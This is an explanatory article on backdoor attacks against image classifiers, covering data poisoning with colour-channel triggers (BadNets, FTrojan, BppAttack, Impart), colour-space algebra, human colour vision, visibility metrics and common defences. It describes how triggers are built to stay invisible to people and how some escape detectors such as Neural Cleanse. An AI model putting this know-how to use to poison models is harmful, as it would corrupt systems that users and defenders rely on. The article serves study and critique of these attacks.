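# Backdoor triggers in image colour channels and their transfer across colour representations

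## What a backdoor trigger is and how images store colour

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing whenever its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and works normally otherwise. In an image classifier, the trigger is a pattern in the picture or a change to it, such as a sticker on a road sign, a bright square in a corner or a faint tint. The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training set and the model learns the backdoor from them during ordinary training.

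Many early triggers were easy to see. A later family of attacks puts the trigger in the colour part of the image and leaves brightness unchanged. These attacks assume that people barely notice small changes of colour, but that a network trained on red, green and blue values still learns them.

### Aeroplanes labelled as birds

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one attack, they took pictures of aeroplanes, changed one pixel near the bottom right to a grey that could pass for cloud, and labelled the pictures as birds. As few as 250 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor. The resulting models classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data, and put close to 90% of triggered test images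 in the attacker's chosen class.

The model learns the trigger during training because the grey pixel is the only thing in those 250 aeroplane pictures that predicts the label "bird", and it does so every time. The ordinary test doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of its images contains the trigger.

Backdoor triggers also work on physical objects. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of American road signs on images that included stop signs with a yellow square, labelled as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images, so it would have passed a routine check. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

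### What the attacker controls

The two experiments assume different attackers. Tran and colleagues' attacker supplies data and knows the network's design and training method, but the victim does the training. Gu and colleagues' attacker runs the whole training process, as a rented cloud service might, and returns a finished model. A victim who outsources training never sees the poisoned images, so the attacker has little need to hide a colour trigger in them. An invisible trigger is useful when a person might look at the training images or at the pictures the model later receives.

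Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *STRIP* that a visible trigger often doesn't hinder an attack, because deployed models usually run without a human watching. They also point out that a camera's imperfections wipe out very small digital changes. They were writing about adversarial examples, which are edits tailored to fool a model without a backdoor on one image, but a faint colour trigger would presumably be lost in the same way if it had to be photographed. Such a trigger is best suited to attacks where the attacker can edit image files directly, both before training and at the moment of attack.

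Even if the trigger is invisible, someone checking the bird folder would still find aeroplanes in it. A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger only to real birds, so every poisoned image has its correct label. This is harder because the network can already learn to recognise those images from the birds themselves, which makes it less likely to rely on the trigger.

### Measuring an attack

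*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the current definitions of three numbers that describe how well an attack works. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

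These measures need care when comparing experiments. Tran and colleagues' 250 images make up 5% of one class but only about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's training set, and the smaller figure matches the definition. Success rates also depend on which test images are counted. Tran and colleagues count only triggered images from the class they attacked, aeroplanes in the example. Abbasi and colleagues define the rate as a probability over the whole test set, so images that already belong to the attacker's target class count as successes. With ten equally sized classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would then score about 10%.

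Other measures describe how far the trigger changes the picture. PSNR, in decibels, comes from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of the clean and the triggered image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the largest value that an 8-bit pixel can take, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. SSIM compares small patches of the two images on their average brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the resulting features, so a lower score means the images are more alike. All three are stand-ins for human judgement, computed without human raters, and their results can differ from that judgement and from one another.

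Many attack papers also run their models through a familiar set of defences:

- Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, searches each class for the smallest pattern that would push every image into it, and flags a class whose pattern is abnormally small.
- STRIP blends an incoming image with a series of other images and raises an alarm if the predicted class hardly changes.
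- Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the regions that drove a prediction, in which a defender can look for a small, odd hot spot.
- Fine-pruning, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images and then briefly retrains the network on clean data.
- Spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues' own method, looks inside each class for a group of images whose internal features stick out along one direction.

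The last of these is still in use, as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) scores suspect images in much the same way. Grad-CAM began as a general tool for explaining a network's predictions, while the other four were built to counter backdoors. Each of the five relies on an expected side effect of a trigger, so it can miss a trigger that lacks that effect. Neural Cleanse, for instance, measures a pattern by the number of pixels it replaces, and even a faint tint over the whole picture replaces all of them.

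### Separating colour from brightness

Screens, cameras and most image classifiers use RGB, which describes a pixel by three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. RGB mixes brightness with colour, since making a pixel brighter means raising all three numbers. Other colour spaces describe the same pixel with different coordinates. YUV and YCbCr, which come from television and digital video, use one number for luminance (Y) and two for chroma, which measure how far blue and red differ from the luminance. HSV uses hue (an angle round a colour wheel), saturation, and value (the largest of the three RGB numbers). Lab uses lightness and two colour axes, green to red and blue to yellow, scaled so that equal steps look roughly equal to people.

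JPEG files normally store YCbCr. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) gives the conversion from RGB:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + 0.5 B − 0.3313 G − 0.1687 R

Cr = 128 + 0.5 R − 0.4187 G − 0.0813 B

and the conversion back:

R = Y + 1.402 (Cr − 128)

B = Y + 1.772 (Cb − 128)

G = Y − 0.71414 (Cr − 128) − 0.34414 (Cb − 128)

The format dates from the early 1990s. It became an international standard in 2011 and 2013, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. The offset of 128 only keeps the chroma values positive. A grey pixel has Cb and Cr values of exactly 128.

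Suppose an attacker adds 5 to Cb. Red does not change because it does not depend on Cb. Green changes by −0.34414 × 5, or −1.72, and blue by 1.772 × 5, or +8.86. Luminance stays the same because these two changes cancel in the luminance sum: 0.587 × (−1.72) + 0.114 × 8.86 ≈ 0. Blue has a much smaller weight than green in that sum, so a small decrease in green offsets a large increase in blue.

Image files store whole numbers, so the change is rounded to (0, −2, +9), which lowers luminance by about 0.15. The table shows these steps for a light brown pixel.

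| Pixel | R | G | B | Y | Cb | Cr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 110 | 70 | 117.40 | 101.25 | 151.25 |
| 5 added to Cb | 150.00 | 108.28 | 78.86 | 117.40 | 106.25 | 151.25 |
| The same, rounded | 150 | 108 | 79 | 117.25 | 106.41 | 151.36 |
| 5 added to R, G and B instead | 155 | 115 | 75 | 122.40 | 101.25 | 151.25 |

The bottom row shows the converse case, where red, green and blue all increase by the same amount. Luminance rises by that amount because its three weights sum to 1, while both chroma values stay the same because the weights for each sum to 0.

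The example also shows that a high PSNR or SSIM score is weak evidence that people cannot see a tint. Applying the rounded change to every pixel gives a mean squared error of (0 + 4 + 81) / 3, or 28.3, and a PSNR of 33.6 dB. Brightening all three channels by about 5.3 levels gives the same PSNR, although it changes only brightness and the tint changes almost only colour. SSIM falls very little in either case. In a patch whose blue values average 120, a uniform rise of 9 leaves the contrast and structure terms unchanged and lowers the brightness term only to about 0.997.

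The Y in an image file is a weighted sum of stored values, which are not proportional to light, so holding Y fixed keeps a pixel's brightness nearly, but not exactly, constant. Less than a quarter of the possible YCbCr combinations correspond to a valid RGB colour. *ITU YCrCb to RGB Standards*, a reference sheet hosted by the University of Texas, gives the range of green after conversion as −134 to 390. Software clips such values to between 0 and 255. A trigger that adds 9 to blue therefore works as designed on the brown pixel, but can add only 3 to a pixel whose blue is already 252. The fall in green then outweighs the rise in blue, and luminance (Y) drops by about 0.8.

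A trigger strength quoted in "UV" units is hard to interpret without knowing which equations the code used. Papers often treat YUV and YCbCr as the same thing, but they measure the same blue and red differences on different scales. *RGB-YUV Conversion* gives blue in YUV proper as Y + 2.03211 U, so adding 5 to U raises blue by 10.2, while adding 5 to Cb raises it by 8.9. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse) prints a "YUV" conversion with the coefficients of YIQ, an older American television system whose colour axes are at a different angle. Two of the signs look like misprints, since the printed formula would give a plain grey pixel a V far from zero.

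### Why a chroma trigger reaches an RGB network

An attacker who works in YCbCr nearly always converts the picture back to RGB, because the victim's network takes RGB input. The conversion doesn't hide the trigger from a network that has no chroma channel.

Gu and colleagues write a layer of a neural network as *a* = φ(*w x* + *b*). The layer multiplies its input *x* by weights *w*, adds a bias *b*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. Now take a network that reads YCbCr, with first-layer weights *w′* and bias *b′*. The conversion from RGB is itself a multiplication and an addition, *x′* = *M x* + *c*, where *M* is the table of nine coefficients above and *c* holds the offsets of 128. Substituting gives

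*w′x′* + *b′* = (*w′M*) *x* + (*w′c* + *b′*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary first layer on RGB, with weights *w′M* and bias *w′c* + *b′*. Whatever the first layer of a YCbCr network can compute, the first layer of an RGB network can compute too, and because *M* has an inverse the reverse also holds. In a convolutional network the first layer slides small filters across the image, and the argument goes through pixel by pixel within each filter. (Padding at the image border can cause small differences, because a padded zero stands for black in RGB and for a shade of green in YCbCr with its offsets.)

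A detector for Cb, for example, needs weights of −0.1687, −0.3313 and 0.5 on the red, green and blue channels. Its output for the RGB change (0, −1.72, +8.86) is 0.57 + 4.43 = 5, the amount the attacker added to Cb. An equal rise in all three channels produces an output of zero.

A network that can represent such a filter may not learn it in training. Gradient descent does not treat all coordinate systems alike, so a network could learn the same trigger faster in one colour space than in another. There is decent evidence, though, that networks develop features dedicated to other kinds of trigger. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in a network that classified handwritten digits, although those images were grey. In their road-sign networks, they found no such filters in the first layer but did find dedicated neurons in the last convolutional layer. Tran and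 colleagues could not separate poisoned from clean images using raw pixel values, but they could using the network's later layers. They suggest that training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well, so a signal that is faint in the input may become stronger inside the network.

In the frequency-domain paper, Wang and colleagues give another reason to expect success. They argue that a change in the chroma channels can affect red, green and blue, which should make it easier to recognise. With the JPEG equations, the attacker must change both chroma channels to affect all three colours, because Cb has no effect on red and Cr has none on blue.

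None of this applies directly to HSV or Lab, whose conversions from RGB are nonlinear. For example, increasing the hue of the brown pixel (150, 110, 70) by 10 degrees raises green by 13.3 and leaves red and blue unchanged. The same increase raises green by only 3.3 on the paler pixel (150, 140, 130), which has the same hue, and changes nothing on a grey pixel. Lab takes cube roots of light intensities, so the RGB change produced by a fixed shift in Lab also depends on the starting colour. A network can still learn a trigger of this kind, but no single first-layer filter detects the shift as a constant, so the network has to learn a pattern that varies with the content of the picture.

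### Three meanings of transfer

Saying that a colour trigger "transfers" can mean quite different things. One is that a trigger designed in another colour space still works after conversion to RGB, on a network trained on RGB images. For YUV and YCbCr, the algebra of the conversion makes this likely, but it is uncertain how much rounding and clipping weaken the trigger and how strong it must be for the network to learn it.

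In another test, the poisoned images are in RGB, but the victim converts all images to YCbCr, HSV or Lab before training and again before use. With YCbCr, the first-layer argument applies in reverse, so the trigger should remain learnable. The result with HSV is harder to predict because a uniform RGB tint changes different pixels in different ways. The rounded change (0, −2, +9) shifts the brown pixel's hue from 30 degrees to about 24.5, but it turns a mid-grey pixel, which had no hue, into a faint blue at about 251 degrees. This variation may make the trigger harder to learn, or some of the larger changes may make it easier. Only retraining a network on the converted images can settle which.

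The remaining test keeps the network unchanged and re-encodes the image, as happens when a website converts an upload to YCbCr and a viewer later converts it back. Colour conversion alone does limited damage. If software rounds Y, Cb and Cr to whole numbers, each is off by at most half a level, and the recovered blue value is off by at most about 1.4 levels before it is rounded too. A nine-level change in blue easily survives this, but a one-level change may vanish at some pixels and double at others. JPEG compression discards much more, especially chroma detail.

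## How well people and networks see small colour changes

A colour trigger has to be hard for people to see and easy for a network to learn. Vision scientists have measured for decades how well people see small colour changes, and their results depend heavily on whether the change forms a fine pattern or covers a broad area.

### Cones, channels and contrast

Daylight vision relies on three kinds of cone cell in the retina, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The visual system adds the L and M signals to form a luminance channel, which registers light against dark. A red-green channel takes the difference between L and M, and a third channel takes the difference between S and the sum of L and M. This third channel is usually called blue-yellow, though vision scientists often prefer yellow-violet. The two colour channels are called opponent channels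 because each subtracts one signal from another.

Researchers measure a channel's sensitivity by showing a viewer stripes on a plain background and lowering the contrast until the viewer can no longer see them. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast at that threshold, so a person who can just see stripes of 2% contrast has a sensitivity of 50. The fineness of the stripes is measured in cycles per degree of visual angle, where a cycle is one light and one dark stripe, or one red and one green. A centimetre seen from 57 cm away spans about one degree.

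Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, asked about 20 people to pick which quarter of a screen contained a small striped patch. They defined contrast by how far the stripes push each cone's signal away from its value on the grey background:

C = √{ ⅓ [ (ΔL/L₀)² + (ΔM/M₀)² + (ΔS/S₀)² ] }

Here L₀, M₀ and S₀ are the cone signals for the background, and ΔL, ΔM and ΔS are the changes. The table gives sensitivities calculated from the curves the team fitted at 200 candelas per square metre, roughly the brightness of a white page on a computer screen.

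| Cycles per degree | Luminance | Red-green | Yellow-violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 506 | 61 |
| 1 | 46 | 399 | 42 |
| 2 | 50 | 221 | 20 |
| 4 | 35 | 86 | 7 |

Luminance sensitivity peaks at about 1.6 cycles per degree and falls on both sides. Colour sensitivity peaks at 0.44 cycles per degree for red-green and 0.33 for yellow-violet. Between 0.5 and 4 cycles per degree, red-green sensitivity falls about sixfold and yellow-violet about ninefold, while luminance sensitivity rises slightly. The colour values at 4 cycles per degree are extrapolated, because Wuerger and colleagues fitted the colour channels only up to 2. In practice, people see finer "colour" stripes somewhat better than the curves predict, probably because the stripes always differ slightly in luminance and the luminance channel detects the difference.

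L and M cones respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so even a strong red-green pattern on a screen has a small cone contrast. The large red-green numbers therefore don't mean that people see red-green differences ten times better than brightness differences, and the shape of each curve is more informative than its height.

Five observers also looked at colour stripes as broad as eight degrees per cycle, and their sensitivity showed no clear decline. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, found sensitivity curves of the same shapes when they fitted one model to 18 sets of measurements, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5. In their model, luminance sensitivity falls for both very broad and very fine patterns, whereas colour sensitivity levels off for very broad ones. They attribute the difference to inhibition between neighbouring parts of the visual field,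 which suppresses broad luminance patterns but affects colour much less.

### Where colour vision gives out

Kathy Mullen's 1985 measurements with colour gratings, still a standard reference, also showed that sensitivity falls as the stripes become finer. Moulden, Kingdom and Wink (1993) put the finest visible colour stripes at around 12 cycles per degree, compared with 30–40 for luminance. Blur in the eye causes part of that limit. Sekiguchi et al. (1993) avoided most of the blur by using lasers to form red and green stripes directly on the retina, and observers could see stripes at 20–27 cycles per degree.

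Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured much higher figures in *Resolution limit of the eye*. They moved a monitor along rails to change how many pixels fit in each degree of the observer's view. Eighteen observers could detect patterns at up to 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. One cycle takes two pixels, so these limits equal 47, 44.5 and 26.5 cycles per degree. The team concluded that halving chroma resolution, as JPEG and video usually do, is justified for yellow-violet but not for red-green.

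The gap between 12 and 44.5 cycles is too large for sharper displays alone to explain. The 2025 experiment didn't match the brightness of the red and green stripes for each observer, so some people may have detected a leftover luminance difference. This hardly matters to an attacker, because a trigger designed to hold luminance fixed for an average viewer will still vary slightly in luminance for most real viewers. The stripes were also close to the strongest contrast the monitor could reproduce, and a faint trigger becomes invisible at a much coarser scale.

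On a mid-grey area of an ordinary screen, the tint from the previous section, which adds 9 to blue and takes 2 from green, increases the S-cone signal by about 13%. Soft stripes that alternate between plain and tinted grey would have a cone contrast of a little under 4%. The yellow-violet threshold for broad stripes is about 1.6%, so people should see broad stripes of this tint easily. By the fitted curve, stripes finer than about 1.5 cycles per degree would fall below threshold. This is a rough estimate for a plain grey background, and the detail in a photograph would hide more.

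How fine a pattern looks depends on how large the picture appears. Consider a trigger that alternates from one pixel to the next across a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide. At the image's natural size on a screen with 60 pixels per degree, the pattern has 30 cycles per degree, and a faint colour difference would be invisible. If someone enlarges the picture to 10 cm and views it from 57 cm, the pattern has 1.6 cycles per degree. Zooming in on a suspicious thumbnail therefore moves the trigger towards the range where colour vision works best.

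The curves support the attackers' premise for fine chroma patterns but count against it for broad ones. A tint over a whole picture is a special case, because the stripes in these experiments always had a neighbouring colour for comparison, while a uniformly tinted picture has no untinted part. Without the original, a viewer could easily attribute a slight cast to the camera or the lighting.

### A distance between colours

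Papers on hidden triggers rarely report vision experiments and mostly rely on PSNR. As with the earlier tint, a chroma error gets almost the same PSNR as a luminance error of equal size. With the JPEG conversion, an error of *d* levels gives a mean squared error of *d*² in luminance alone, 1.09 *d*² in Cb alone and 0.83 *d*² in Cr alone. PSNR also does not depend on how the errors are arranged, so a fine pattern and a broad tint can have identical scores.

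CIEDE2000, the current colour-difference formula of the International Commission on Illumination, is meant to follow human judgement more closely. It starts from Lab and divides the difference between two colours into lightness (ΔL′), colourfulness (ΔC′) and hue (ΔH′). The standard calls the second of these chroma, but it means only the distance from grey, whereas chroma in YCbCr covers hue as well. The formula is

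ΔE₀₀ = √[ *l*² + *c*² + *h*² + R_T *c h* ]

where *l* = ΔL′/(k_L S_L), *c* = ΔC′/(k_C S_C) and *h* = ΔH′/(k_H S_H). The *k* factors allow for viewing conditions and normally equal 1. The *S* factors adjust for how sensitive people are in different parts of colour space. S_C, for example, grows with colourfulness, because people notice an extra bit of colour more readily on grey than on something already vivid. R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues. Engineers often take a ΔE₀₀ of about 1 as the smallest difference that people notice.

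The previous section's tint has the same PSNR, 33.6 dB, as a rise of 5.3 levels in all three channels. On mid-grey, the CIEDE2000 difference is about 2.0 for the brightening and 6.2 for the tint, and on the light brown pixel it is about 2.1 and 4.0. By this measure, a broad colour change is two to three times as noticeable as a brightness change with the same PSNR, which is the opposite of what the attackers assume.

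CIEDE2000 is calculated from two colours without regard to the surrounding pixels, so averaging it over an image overestimates how visible fine chroma patterns are. SSIM includes neighbouring pixels, but some software computes it on a greyscale copy of the image, so a colour change that leaves luminance the same barely affects the score.

### Impart: training against the formula

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Impart*, built an attack that minimises CIEDE2000 directly. Their attacker is an untrusted training service that can alter the data and the training schedule but doesn't know the design of the victim's network. The attacker first trains a substitute network *g* on clean images. For each image *x* to be poisoned, the method then searches for a small change δ that minimises

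Loss(*g*(*x* + δ), target) + γ‖δ‖₂ + ‖ΔE₀₀(*x* + δ, *x*)‖₂

The first term changes the picture so that the substitute network detects features of the attacker's class in it. The second term, weighted by γ, keeps the change in RGB values small, and the third keeps the colour difference small. The search alternates between making the change effective and making it less visible.

This objective does not restrict the change to chroma. Given the values above, it should penalise tints on grey surfaces more than changes in colourfulness where a picture is already vivid.

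Zhao and colleagues compared Impart with two earlier attacks, WaNet and BppAttack (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022). WaNet's trigger is a slight geometric warp. BppAttack's trigger reduces each colour channel from 256 levels to 32 and then applies dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that smooth areas don't break into bands. Without dithering, the brown pixel (150, 110, 70) would become (148, 107, 74). The trigger changes luminance as well as chroma, so BppAttack is only a partial test of the idea that people miss colour changes.

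The two attacks have nearly equal SSIM scores. BppAttack scores 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and Impart scores 0.992–0.995, while BppAttack is very slightly ahead on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs. Their CIEDE2000 scores differ widely, at roughly 90–120 for BppAttack and 20–38 for Impart across three datasets. Zhao and colleagues explain that reducing the number of levels preserves a picture's structure but loses colour information, and that SSIM doesn't capture this loss.

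These scores look like the combined measure in the third term of the objective, which is the square root of the summed squares over all pixels. They are too large to be averages per pixel, since black and white are only 100 apart. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so dividing a score by 32 gives a typical difference per pixel. On CIFAR-10 this is about 3.5 for BppAttack, above the usual threshold of 1, and 0.6–0.8 for Impart, below it.

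Hiding the trigger better eventually weakens it. The table shows the results on GTSRB as Zhao and colleagues raised γ, using an attack meant to make the network label images from each class as the next class.

| γ | CIEDE2000 (whole image) | Attack success rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9 | 98.5% | 40.2 dB |
| 10 | 28.6 | 98.9% | 47.5 dB |
| 30 | 18.5 | 95.9% | 64.6 dB |
| 50 | 11.5 | 85.4% | 84.3 dB |
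| 100 | 4.3 | 55.8% | 125.6 dB |

At γ = 30, the typical colour difference per pixel is just under 0.6, and the attack still works on 96% of images. This is decent evidence that a network can learn to respond to colour changes too small for most people to notice.

The PSNR column is less trustworthy. The smallest change an ordinary 32 × 32 image file can store, one level in one channel of one pixel, gives 83 dB. An average of 125.6 dB means either that the changes were too small to store or that the method left some images practically untouched. Part of the success in the bottom rows might disappear once the attacker saves the pictures as normal files.

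### Forty people and fifty road signs

The BppAttack paper also reports one of the few sizeable tests on people. Wang and colleagues picked 25 GTSRB images at random and made a triggered copy of each for each of six attacks, giving 50 images per attack. They explained to 40 participants how the attacks worked and what to look for, then asked them to decide whether each image carried a trigger. The test of CCIBA, a later attack on the chroma channels, used six people.

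The "fooling rate" is the share of wrong answers.

| Attack | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Blended (a faint second picture) | 2.3% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| SIG (a wave pattern) | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| ReFool (a fake reflection) | 5.2% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 42.0% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | 50.7% | 48.1% | 49.4% |

The 49.4% error rate for BppAttack means that participants did essentially no better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. If each participant judged all 50 images, there were 2,000 answers, and chance variation in the error rate would be around two percentage points.

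Wang and colleagues say that their attack, BppAttack, does 1.60 times better than the previous best under human inspection. This appears to be participants' 49.4% error rate with BppAttack divided by their 30.9% error rate with WaNet. The ratio is hard to interpret because people who guess are right about half the time, so even a perfectly invisible trigger would score only 1.62. Participants were right 69% of the time with WaNet and 51% with BppAttack.

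This result seems to conflict with the colour-difference scores. BppAttack's CIEDE2000 value on GTSRB works out at about 3 per pixel, a difference people should notice between two plain patches side by side. Dithering probably makes the change harder to see by turning the error into fine grain that the eye smooths over. The task probably made it harder too, because participants judged whether images looked altered one at a time, and a road sign photographed in poor light at 32 × 32 pixels already looks rough.

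A side-by-side test, in which people see the original next to the triggered copy, would show whether the difference is visible. Judging single images shows only whether a picture looks suspicious to someone who doesn't know how it should look. A tint could easily be visible side by side but raise no suspicion when seen alone. The single-image test is fairer when an attacker submits new photographs to a working system, because nobody there has the originals. It is too lenient when the training data come from a public collection such as CIFAR-10, because a defender can download the original files and detect the change by subtracting them from the triggered copies.

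### When a network learns the cue

A network receives stored numbers, so it isn't limited by blur in the eye or the spacing of cones. Networks trained on natural images may still develop sensitivities similar to people's. Ashraf and colleagues review earlier studies that looked for contrast sensitivity curves, including colour ones, in networks trained for tasks such as removing noise or recognising objects. The curves correlated with human data but weren't accurate enough to predict it.

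Evidence also suggests that classifiers use colour to make decisions. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) cite earlier work showing that features inside networks depend on hue and colourfulness, and that distorted colours can impair recognition. They also varied the colour of a visible trigger, either a mask or sunglasses, in networks trained to classify hair colour in photographs of faces. When the attacker wanted black hair labelled as blond, white masks succeeded 91.7% of the time and black masks 84.7%. When the attacker wanted blond hair labelled as black, black masks succeeded 99.9% of the time and white masks 91.3%. Networks seem to learn a trigger more easily when it resembles the target class. But black and white differ only in luminance, so the experiment provides little evidence about chroma.

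The behaviour of a network trained on clean data does not reliably predict that of a poisoned one. In clean data, a faint colour pattern is unrelated to the label, so a filter that detects it does not help classify images. Poisoning links the pattern to the label and makes the filter useful, as happened with the grey pixel on the aeroplanes.

In Impart, Zhao and colleagues also tested their perturbations as plain adversarial examples on networks they had not poisoned. With a single target class, these succeeded on 17.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 6.5% of GTSRB images and 1.5% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. After poisoning, the success rates were at least 98%, 99.7% and 99.4%. Training on poisoned images made the networks sensitive to changes that otherwise usually had little effect.

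A network can also add up evidence from many pixels. Suppose a trigger shifts each of *N* pixels by δ in a known pattern, and the picture's own variation has a standard deviation of σ and is uncorrelated between pixels. A filter matched to the pattern collects a signal of *N*δ, while the standard deviation of the summed variation is only √*N* σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √*N* δ/σ. For a shift of 2 levels and a standard deviation of 20, the ratio is 0.1 at one pixel but 3.2 over a 32 × 32 image.

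Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, which helps an attacker whose trigger alternates over short distances, because the neighbouring values largely cancel out and leave the trigger. Natural variation doesn't cancel this way for a broad tint, since whole pictures differ in their average colour. Ashraf and colleagues note that natural images rarely have strong contrast at fine scales. Fine chroma patterns should therefore be the hardest for people to see and among the easiest for a network to separate from the picture, as long as its filters are small enough to respond to them.

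Even so, networks don't learn every faint trigger. Wang and colleagues report that BppAttack's changes are so small that ordinary training on the poisoned data has trouble converging. They had to control the training itself, using adversarial examples to teach the network to ignore other small changes and respond only to the reduced colour levels. The attack then succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 94.5%. Zhao and colleagues ran the published code, which failed to converge when 10% of the training images carried the trigger, so they used 20%.

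An attacker who can only contribute data has a harder time. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, added BppAttack-type triggers to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, kept every label correct and did not alter the training process. With randomly chosen images, the attack success rate was 1.2–1.4%, about what ordinary mistakes would produce. They then chose images that a network repeatedly classified correctly and then got wrong again during a trial run, with mistakes spread over several classes. With the same kinds of trigger and poisoning rate, success rose to 83–84%.

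The triggers were equally faint in both cases, so their visibility to the network can't explain the difference. Hard images weaken the usual obstacle to a clean-label attack because the object is a less reliable clue to the label than the trigger is.

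## FTrojan: fine wave patterns in the chroma channels

The contrast measurements in the previous section favour colour triggers made of very fine patterns. FTrojan, from the 2021 frequency-domain paper by Wang and colleagues, uses such a trigger. It adds two faint waves to an image's chroma channels and leaves luminance unchanged. (BppAttack, whose first author is also called Wang, is by a different team.) Researchers still used FTrojan as a comparison in 2026.

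### How the trigger is made

FTrojan's attacker can alter part of the training data but neither knows nor controls the victim's network. To poison an image, the attacker converts it from RGB to YUV, divides the U and V channels into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The attacker then increases two of the resulting coefficients, reverses the transform, and converts the image back to RGB.

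The DCT rewrites a block as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns, with indices (k₁, k₂) running from (0, 0) to (31, 31). The two parts of an index count the half-cycles that the wave makes down and across the block, so (0, 0) is a flat colour and (31, 31) is close to a checkerboard of single pixels. Each pattern has a coefficient, which measures how strongly it is present in the block:

X(k₁, k₂) = Σ Σ x(n₁, n₂) · c(n₁, k₁) · c(n₂, k₂)

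c(n, k) = √(2/32) · cos(π(2n + 1)k / 64)

Here x(n₁, n₂) is the value of the pixel in row n₁ and column n₂, and the sums run over all rows and columns. When k is 0, c is √(1/32) instead. (The paper prints 2/√32 where the standard formula has √(2/32), but its PSNR figures fit the standard formula.)

By default, FTrojan raises the coefficients at (15, 15), a middle frequency, and (31, 31), the highest. Smoothing filters easily remove high frequencies, while lower ones survive smoothing but are easier to see, so the team chose one of each. The increase is 30 for small images and 50 for larger ones. Raising a coefficient by 30 adds a wave with peaks of 30 × 2/32, or about 1.9 levels. Where the peaks of the two waves coincide, both chroma values rise by up to 3.75. Under the JPEG equations, a rise of 3.75 in both values raises red by 5.3 and blue by 6.6, and lowers green by 4.0.

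Because the DCT and the colour conversion are linear, FTrojan adds the same RGB pattern to every block of every image, apart from rounding and clipping. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can therefore compute the pattern once and add it to new pictures. They also suggest printing it on a near-transparent film and sticking the film on a real object, but they report no test of this, and a camera would probably fail to capture differences of a few levels.

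At a CIFAR-10 picture's natural size, the coarser wave has about 20 cycles per degree, too fine for such a faint colour difference to be visible. Enlarging the picture to 10 cm, as in the earlier example, lowers this to about one cycle per degree, which is much easier to see. Without testing human viewers, the team judged from example pictures that increases of up to 100 cause no obvious abnormality, and otherwise relied on computed scores.

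### Results on five datasets

Wang and colleagues put the trigger in 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as the attacker's class. They trained small convolutional networks on the first three datasets in the table and ResNet50, a much deeper network, on the other two.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.40% | 99.36% | 99.94% |
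| GTSRB (road signs) | 97.20% | 96.63% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.12% | 86.05% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 16 classes) | 79.60% | 78.63% | 99.38% |
| PubFig (faces of 60 people) | 89.50% | 88.62% | 99.83% |

The default attack has an average success rate of 99.67% and an average loss of clean accuracy of 0.71 percentage points. The paper gives these figures as 98.78% and 0.56 points, but those are the averages over all 23 backdoored models in the results table, including variants that use other channels or frequencies.

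MNIST images are greyscale, so FTrojan puts the trigger in their single brightness channel. The 99.94% success rate shows that a network can learn a brightness pattern of this strength almost perfectly when the images have little fine detail, but it is not evidence about colour.

The accuracy losses are small compared with the variation between training runs. The *Supplementary Material* (2022) to the conference version of the paper describes models trained with the trigger in different numbers of blocks. Their clean accuracy on PubFig, which has only 800 test images, ranged from 81.4% to 88.6% with no steady trend, so a loss of half a point could easily be chance.

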